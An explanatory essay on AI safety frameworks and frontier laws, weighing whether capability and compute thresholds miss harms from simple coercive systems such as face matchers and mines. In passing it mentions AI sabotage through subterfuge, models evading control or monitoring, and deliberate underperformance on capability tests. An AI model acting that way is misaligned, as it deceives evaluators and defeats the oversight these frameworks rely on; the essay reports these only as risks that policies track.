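# Capability Thresholds in AI Governance and the Serious Harms Done by Simple Systems

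## What capability thresholds are and what they are accused of missing

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards or stop. The idea took hold among companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that ties them to tests and safeguards. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic released the first such policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. METR compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Some lawmakers now build on the same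 idea, as in California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Capability thresholds place the strictest duties on the developers of the most capable models. Critics object that cheap, crude devices can also do serious harm. A landmine has no intelligence, but it can kill whoever steps on it. A face-matching program can do only one thing, but police can arrest the wrong person because of its output. Critics argue that a rule that applies only to highly capable systems will miss such harm, even if it works as intended.

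### How a framework works

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two main components. A company first decides which capability levels would make it too dangerous to continue without more protection. It then commits to reducing the risk if a model reaches one of those levels, or to halting if the protection seems insufficient. In practice, the company names a danger, sets a capability level, tests for it, and applies the safeguards when a model reaches it.

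OpenAI went through all four in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity risk, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Early in August, OpenAI's staff tested Astra, which was still unreleased, and concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then began restricting network and tool access for its more capable models and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met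 the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The safeguards began before OpenAI was sure and before anyone had used Astra in an attack, which is the attraction of fixing the level in advance. They also take computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead. But a test of ability triggered them, so a device that would fail every such test would never trigger them, whatever people did with it.

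### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Two other kinds of threshold appear in the same debates, and a valid objection to one kind may not apply to another.

The Astra case is one example of a capability threshold in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes another, triggered when an AI system can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

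A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a model falls under a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely or how large a harm may be, regardless of the model's abilities. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

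*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, whereas estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. The paper therefore recommends compute thresholds as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds, it argues, should for now mostly help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

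Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how that last step could go. For each way in which somebody might misuse a model, they write the expected harm in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. The model's contribution is the difference between this product with AI and without it. Take some invented numbers. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the expected harm is $10 million. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%. There are now 60 successes a year instead of 20, the harm is $30 million, and the model has added $20 million. A risk threshold would state how much added harm is too much. The matching capability threshold would be the level of skill at which a model's help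 pushes the sum past that limit.

This formula has no term for intelligence. A model's ability matters only through its effect on N, P and h, which other factors can also change. For example, N is very large when an army scatters hundreds of thousands of crude devices.

### Simple systems and coercive use

A simple system is a cheap, narrow system without general ability. It may be machine-learned, like a program that compares a face in a photograph with a database. It may be rule-based, like a points formula that puts names on a list of suspects, or purely mechanical, like the pressure plate of a mine. (Whether a mine also counts as an autonomous weapon is a separate dispute.)

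Coercive use is the use of a system to stop, search, detain, penalise, injure or kill people, or to threaten to do so. A network of microphones that detects gunfire is in coercive use when officers drive to the spot and search the people they find there, but not when a hospital uses it to plan ambulance shifts. Much of the harm from coercive use comes from false positives, which are alerts, matches or triggers for something other than the intended target. But a correct face match can also do harm, for example by helping a government to detain a peaceful protester.

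Simple systems are easily confused with small but capable models. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a compute cut-off may exclude smaller models with harmful capabilities, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computation. Pistillo points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train and outscored GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on several benchmarks. Such models are a real problem for compute thresholds but much less of one for capability thresholds. The remedy there is to test more models, because a tester who measures an ability directly will find it in a small model as well as in a large one.

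Unlike a small model, a gunshot sensor has no hidden ability for a tester to find. Likewise, biological and cyber evaluations would not show how many people a landmine will maim. So evidence that small models are becoming dangerous does not support the accusation that thresholds miss serious harms done by simple systems, and better testing of small models would not answer it.

A narrow system is not always a simple one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems, though they are expensive and sophisticated. Whether a system is narrow can also be unclear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts programs that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose because people can adapt them to many tasks. The systems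 that matter for the accusation are far from borderline.

### The accusation in four claims

Several sources make milder versions of the accusation. Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks tend to cover a subset of risks, and that unlawful surveillance is among those that "receive less emphasis". Pistillo reports the criticism that frameworks should be broader and cover today's risks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related complaint that both company frameworks and compute rules concern what developers must do and hardly address who may obtain the capability.

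None of these amounts to the full charge that governance by capability threshold overlooks serious harms from simple systems used coercively. That charge combines four claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

1. The omission claim: the texts of the frameworks, and of the laws modelled on them, leave simple systems out.
2. The seriousness claim: the harms that people do with these systems are serious.
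3. The gap claim: no other rule catches those harms.
4. The remedy claim: a different kind of threshold or rule would do better.

The frameworks do not cover police sensors or mines, but that omission alone does not show that these systems were overlooked. To overlook something is to miss what should have had attention, and a document with a limited purpose properly leaves out a great deal. A city's fire code contains no rules on food poisoning, but the city is not overlooking food poisoning if it also has a food hygiene code and inspectors to enforce it.

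Framework authors make much the same defence. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, but the company writes that these "are not the only risks we consider important" and addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Bengio and colleagues likewise confine their report to risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI and mean it to complement work on human rights, fairness and privacy.

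Division of labour is a good defence of the frameworks only if something else covers the harms they leave out. Anthropic's Usage Policy governs what people do with Anthropic's models. It does not bind a police force that buys microphones from another firm, or an army that lays mines. Rules for those cases would have to come from police law, data protection, weapons treaties and whatever else might apply. The charge of overlooking therefore depends on the gap claim as well as the omission claim. If the omission claim is true but the gap claim is false, the frameworks are narrow but governance as a whole has no gap. If both are true, there is a gap, and how much it matters depends on the seriousness claim.

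The frameworks' own definitions of serious harm may be the wrong standard for judging whether simple systems cause it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises that definition as too loosely tied to the company's thresholds. Neither a wrongful arrest nor ten thousand unjustified searches would meet it, yet criminal law and human rights law treat even a single unlawful killing or detention as a grave matter. A fair test of whether simple systems do serious harm has to consider how badly each person is hurt as well as how many people are affected, and it should not require all the harm to occur in one event.

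The remedy claim does not follow from the other three. Even if there is a gap and the harms in it are grave, lawmakers could leave capability thresholds as they are and fill the gap with a separate law. That law could be a use-based rule, triggered by what people use a system for, such as identifying suspects. It could be a function-based rule, triggered by what a device does, such as exploding when a person touches it, however crude the device is. It could also set a risk threshold, which in principle applies at any level of ability. Anyone who wants one of these to replace capability thresholds, rather than supplement them, must also show that it would deal with a model like Astra at least as well.

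### Which evidence bears on which claim

The main evidence for the omission claim is the wording of the frameworks and laws. Assessing the claim mostly means reading them carefully and checking their dates, because companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

The seriousness claim needs evidence from the world. Audits of police technology compare a system's alerts with what officers found when they arrived, which gives a rough idea of how many people it exposes to needless stops, but they can seldom show what would have happened without the system. Controlled tests measure errors on cases where the researcher already knows the right answer, such as whose face is in a photograph. Field trials compare places or periods with and without the technology. Court files and investigations trace a single injury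 from a system's output, through an officer's decision, to a person being jailed. They are good evidence that a kind of harm happens and how, but poor evidence of how often, because most people harmed this way never sue. For mines, casualty records count the dead and injured directly, though not every death in a war is reported.

Evidence on the gap claim comes from the record of other laws. To refute the claim, a statute must cover the system in question and have no police or military exemption that excludes the case, and an authority must enforce it. If a statute exists but does not meet all these conditions, the claim is still partly true.

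The remedy claim is the hardest to test, because it compares the present rules with rules that mostly do not exist. Theoretical argument can establish whether a proposed trigger would cover simple systems and what it would cost to apply, but not whether anyone would obey it. The mine treaties come closest to a test, because states adopted function-based rules under them and kept some count of casualties before and after. Even that comparison needs care, because annual deaths from mines also depend on which wars are under way and how much money donors give for clearance.

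## What the safety frameworks and frontier laws cover

Critics are right that the main company frameworks and frontier laws omit simple systems. A gunshot sensor, a face matcher or a mine would not qualify for coverage under any of them. The texts do cover frontier models, but most attach no duty to their use in stopping, searching or jailing people, because the dangers they list are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and a few others. Critics mention this second omission less often.

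### Three company frameworks

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July, as current. It contains four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is higher and covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind weapons with effects as severe as those of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of subterfuge to carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

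Anthropic uses the term "catastrophe" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no minimum number of deaths. Its policy does not mention surveillance, policing or weapons targeting. It does mention weapons development, but as one of the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power.

In a passage that comes closer to coercive use, Anthropic expects that the sabotage threshold may later apply to AI systems deployed within government. This threshold, listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to. A police force's suspect list produced by a points formula might meet that part of the test, but it would still fall short of the threshold because the formula has no capacity for autonomous, goal-directed deception.

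OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI defines severe harm by numbers, such as thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

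OpenAI also has a rule for deciding which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Mines would meet several of these conditions. Their harm is measurable, since hospitals and clearance teams can count the victims, and an amputation is irreversible. But armies used mines long before anyone trained a language model, so the danger is not novel, and OpenAI's rule would exclude mines however many people they killed.

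OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which might pose severe risks but do not yet meet the conditions for the first list. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says these include long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and nuclear and radiological dangers. It does not name police uses.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. It is built around capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a domain that combines misalignment with automated machine-learning research. Surveillance, policing and weapons targeting are not among the domains. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation in September 2025,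 with a level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 added "tracked" capability levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes these levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

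### Why the companies keep the scope narrow

The companies give different reasons for this narrow scope. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the measures that matter most for the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, rather than expand "to address every obligation we face". Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and presents its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices. OpenAI's novelty condition implies a further reason, that a framework for frontier models should address what those models make newly possible.

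The severity of the harm is the weaker reason for leaving out simple systems, since a crude weapon can kill a great many people. The stronger reason is that the frameworks address new risks, which a company can limit by withholding its own model if the model makes a biological attack easier. It has no such control over a pressure plate. Anthropic's policy covers its own models, so it would be unreasonable to blame the company for leaving out mines.

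That defence does not extend to what customers do with the companies' own products, for which the companies rely on other documents. OpenAI, for example, decided to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Usage policies may also cover police work, but because the frameworks omit it, a model's use in policing cannot trigger their strictest safeguards or a halt to development.

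### The wider set of frameworks

These three companies are fairly typical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, theirs and those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR looked for shared components, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting. The comparison suits the omission claim because it shows what the policies have in common without grading them. But it is partly out of date. It used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which Anthropic has since completely rewritten.

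The rewrite changed how firmly Anthropic commits itself more than which kinds of danger the policy covers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

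The other comparative study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The study found that companies generally set no quantitative limits on acceptable risk and did not search systematically for unknown risks.

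Those poor scores are only indirect evidence for the omission claim, because a framework could score 100% for its handling of biological and cyber risks without covering any police tools. The finding about unknown risks is the most relevant, since a company that looks only for the dangers already on its list will not add new ones. But wrongful arrests and mine injuries are already known, so a better search would not add them to the framework unless the company also changed its view of what the framework was for.

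NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks differ most from the usual pattern. NVIDIA, which makes chips and also releases models, considers a model's intended use and degree of autonomy as well as its capabilities, and lists unlawful discrimination at scale among its risks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on foreseeable harms in its customers' settings, such as insecure code or an illegally discriminatory decision. A model that helped to rank suspects by ethnicity would fit either framework more naturally than it would fit Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. A safety framework can therefore cover ordinary harms to individuals, though both of these apply only to the company's own models.

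### California and New York

Frontier regulation in California, New York and the EU built on companies' safety frameworks, according to GovAI. Legislators adopted much of the frameworks' scope along with their methods.

California came first. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, shows how many conditions a system has to meet:

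1. It must be an AI model, which means a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs.
2. It must be a foundation model. Its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output, and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
3. Its training must have used more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer.
4. For the full set of duties, the developer and its affiliates must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

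A developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue test must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to write a framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, so the full duties apply to fewer developers.

In the act, the legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also recognised that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later and that another law might then be necessary. But this concession applies to foundation models, and a narrow program would remain outside the act even if legislators lowered the compute threshold and removed the revenue test.

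The review built into California's law is unlikely to extend the law to cheap devices. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its recommendations must keep those definitions aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced companies.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of how much the developer had spent on computing. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version applies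 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Harm from a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident requirement excludes most harm that happens to people one at a time.

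Under California's definition, a risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, however many are harmed across separate incidents. A system that led to one serious injury every day for ten years would hurt about 3,650 people, but the risk would not qualify because each incident would injure only one person. By contrast, in the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for expected harm, N × P × h, the number of attempts (N) counts as much as the harm done by each success (h).

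A wrongful arrest counts for even less. Detention is neither death nor serious injury, so h is zero unless the prisoner is also seriously injured, and a thousand such arrests would still total zero. They would not meet the property damage test either, because a lost job or a month in a cell is not property damage on the scale of a billion dollars.

The act leaves a little room for argument because it defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident" alone. A lawyer might claim that one faulty software update that injured a hundred people in different cities was a single incident, and some such cases could succeed. This argument would not bring a mine or a gunshot sensor under the act, because neither is a frontier model.

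For frontier models, other parts of the definition are as restrictive as the single-incident condition. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. False imprisonment is not on the list. In most police uses, an officer decides whether to make the arrest, so the developer can point to human oversight, though a court might doubt whether that oversight was meaningful if the officer approved every match without looking. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it is even less likely to cover federal policing and military operations.

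California also requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights, if it causes even one death or bodily injury. The legislature used this lower threshold for incidents that have already happened and kept the threshold of 50 for the risks that developers must assess in advance.

The single-incident condition was a choice. New York's original bill counted 100 deaths or serious injuries as critical harm without requiring them to come from one event, so harm could in principle have accumulated. Later amendments replaced that definition with one modelled on California's. Even the original definition, though, covered only harm that came through a frontier model and by one of the two listed routes.

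### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The EU's AI Act covers a much broader range of harms. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, has no revenue test and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A pattern of wrongful arrests could count as harm to fundamental rights.

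The Act's entry test is still narrow. "High-impact" capabilities means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, for instance because it has very many users, but only if it is a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A face-matching system would be excluded for the same reason.

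The list of risks is also narrower in practice than the Act's definition. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter also tells providers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the drafters later removed it from the group that every signatory must assess. That draft came closer than any other frontier text to covering the harms of suspect lists and biased face matching.

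LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* stresses that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the Code is binding. A court could read the Act more broadly. However, the Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they follow it. The four named risks are therefore likely to get most of the attention, even if the Act's definition could cover others.

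Besides its systemic-risk tier, the AI Act includes bans and a separate set of rules for high-risk systems. Both depend on how a system is used, and both apply to some police uses of narrow software.

### Proposals for a federal law

Recent proposals in the United States would make the duties stricter without extending them to more kinds of systems. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026 and written mainly for the federal government, would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

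The plan concentrates on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term. The company expects the list to change as understanding improves, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to supplement the compute threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The plan mentions "surveillance" only as something governments should build to withstand biological and cyber threats, along with stockpiles and hardened infrastructure.

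Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the whole field. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess risk whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block a release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, which goes beyond any frontier law now in force in California.

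The mandatory tests would cover risks related to biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, as well as "other key national security risks". That last category is open-ended, so an agency might use it to test whether a model could pick targets for an army. The agency could not use it to inspect a minefield or a police microphone, because the duty to test applies to developers of frontier models. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, but he proposes to keep them from building powerful AI first by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and better protecting model weights. Governments can already buy or build simple systems without those chips, equipment or weights.

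A narrow federal law would do more damage to the governance of simple systems if it also stopped states from legislating about AI in general. Both proposals try to prevent this. Anthropic argues that any federal override of state law should cover only the specific frontier functions that Congress takes on. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave existing liability for negligence intact. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees on frontier regulation but would accept some federal override on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels. If Congress also treated police software as an ordinary matter and overrode state law on it, a state could lose the power to regulate a face matcher that the federal frontier law did not cover.

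### Five systems at the entry test

The table shows how each text applies to five systems. "In" means that the system can make its developer subject to the text, but not that every use of the system creates a duty.

| Text | Entry test | Gunshot detector | Face matcher | Suspect-scoring list | Victim-activated mine | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's own AI, at a listed level of ability or reliance | Out | Out | Out | Out | In, if Anthropic's |
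| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's own model, with a tracked capability | Out | Out | Out | Out | In, if OpenAI's |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google's own frontier model, at a critical or tracked level | Out | Out | Out | Out | In, if Google's |
| SB 53 | Foundation model, over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Out: one task | Out: one task | Out: a points formula | Out: no inference | In |
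| RAISE Act | Frontier model, over 10^26 operations; large developer | Out: one task | Out: one task | Out: a points formula | Out: no inference | In |
| EU systemic-risk tier | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Out: narrow | Out: narrow | Out: narrow | Out: not a model | In |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Model over 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |
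| Amodei's proposal | Frontier model | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |

The face matcher has the best claim of the four simple systems, since it is a trained neural network and its developer may have used millions of photographs. A rough calculation shows how far short it falls. Suppose that the network performs 24 billion operations to process one picture, that training on a picture costs three times as much as processing it, and that the developer runs through 40 million pictures 20 times. The total is

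24 × 10^9 × 3 × 40 × 10^6 × 20 ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations.

These figures are illustrative but realistic in size. The EU's presumption begins at about 170,000 times the matcher's training compute, and California's threshold is about 1.7 million times as high. A developer could train the matcher with a thousand times as much compute and remain far below both, and it would still be able to do only one thing.

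Coverage of the suspect list could change more easily. A simple formula that adds points for past arrests and known associates is clearly not covered. But a vendor could replace the formula with a frontier language model that reads police files and ranks the people in them. The underlying model would then be covered, although the police would use the new list exactly as they had used the old one. The vendor would usually remain outside SB 53, because the law places its duties on whoever trained the frontier model, and the vendor would only be sending it files.

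Suppose officers relying on this new list wrongly arrest 200 people in a year. Under SB 53, the model's developer would have published a framework and tested for catastrophic risks, but it would not have to report the arrests, because officers made each decision, nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and no single incident injured more than 50 people. Under the EU's systemic-risk tier, the arrests might lead to a report, because a "serious incident" includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the police had kept their points formula and arrested the same 200 people, neither set of rules would have applied.

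## The theoretical arguments for and against thresholds

The main defenders of thresholds claim that a threshold can identify, early enough for testing, the few models that might cause very large harm among the thousands that developers release each year. They do not claim that thresholds deal with every harm from AI. Some critics reply that thresholds are bad at identifying these models. Others object that even a well-placed threshold leaves out too much, and this second objection matters more for simple systems.

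### Thresholds as filters

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, and regulators cannot test everything. They need an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best one available. Compute is easy to measure and forecast, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the threshold while using the same methods also ends up with a weaker model.

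Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and 10^26 about $70 million. A company that can spend that much can probably afford to run tests and write a report, while a university laboratory or a start-up stays below the threshold and has no obligations under it.

Heim and Koessler would mostly use compute to trigger modest duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. If the tests showed the model to be harmless, the developer could drop the precautions it had already taken. Regulators in other fields work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

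A regulator could instead skip the filter and test every model's capabilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives several reasons not to rely on such tests alone. Evaluators have no standard method, so two evaluators may get different results for the same model. A test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that there is none, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose. The results also arrive after the developer has paid for training, which is too late to decide who should protect a training run against theft.

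The cost of testing every new model would fall hardest on small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that making such tests compulsory would be "a death knell for many startups". Suppose that developers release 5,000 models a year and each evaluation costs $200,000. Testing all of them would cost $1 billion, whereas using a compute filter to select 20 for testing would cut that to $4 million. If six of the 5,000 are dangerous and five of those are among the 20 selected, finding the sixth would cost another $996 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the sixth model could do, which nobody knows before testing it.

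These arguments are compatible with regulating police software. Heim and Koessler write that "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". They want rules against discrimination in hiring or public services to depend on how people use a system, and they want liability and criminal law to apply regardless of compute. Transformer also calls compute thresholds poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias. Like the companies' defence of their frameworks, the filter argument relies on other rules to address the harms that thresholds miss.

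### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute predicts danger only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and too changeable to support a fixed threshold in law.

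Hooker cites cases where a small model beats a much larger one. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She attributes such results to better data and training methods, and to extra computation when a model is used, which training totals leave out. She also points out that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 includes a justification for that figure. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but this pattern appears far below either threshold.

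Hooker's comparisons between models are weaker than they look because they count parameters, not compute. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one, so Llama's better score does not by itself show that compute matters less. Research on training methods gives more direct evidence that it does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have been worth a doubling of the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

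Anthropic gave the critics stronger evidence on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. He defended the lower threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic has recommended since June, although it would probably bring more of the company's own models under the rules.

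In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models trained with more than 10^26 operations as beyond the frontier. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually. Within about two years, some of the models advancing the frontier were below that figure.

How much this weakens the case for a filter depends on how much compute the most capable models used. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. If they did, new dangers may still appear first above the threshold, as Transformer predicted, and the filter would catch them there. It would fail later, when models trained with less compute gained the same abilities.

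Replacing compute with loss would not solve the problem. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In an example Radar Digital gives from his data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

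### Puri's study of small models

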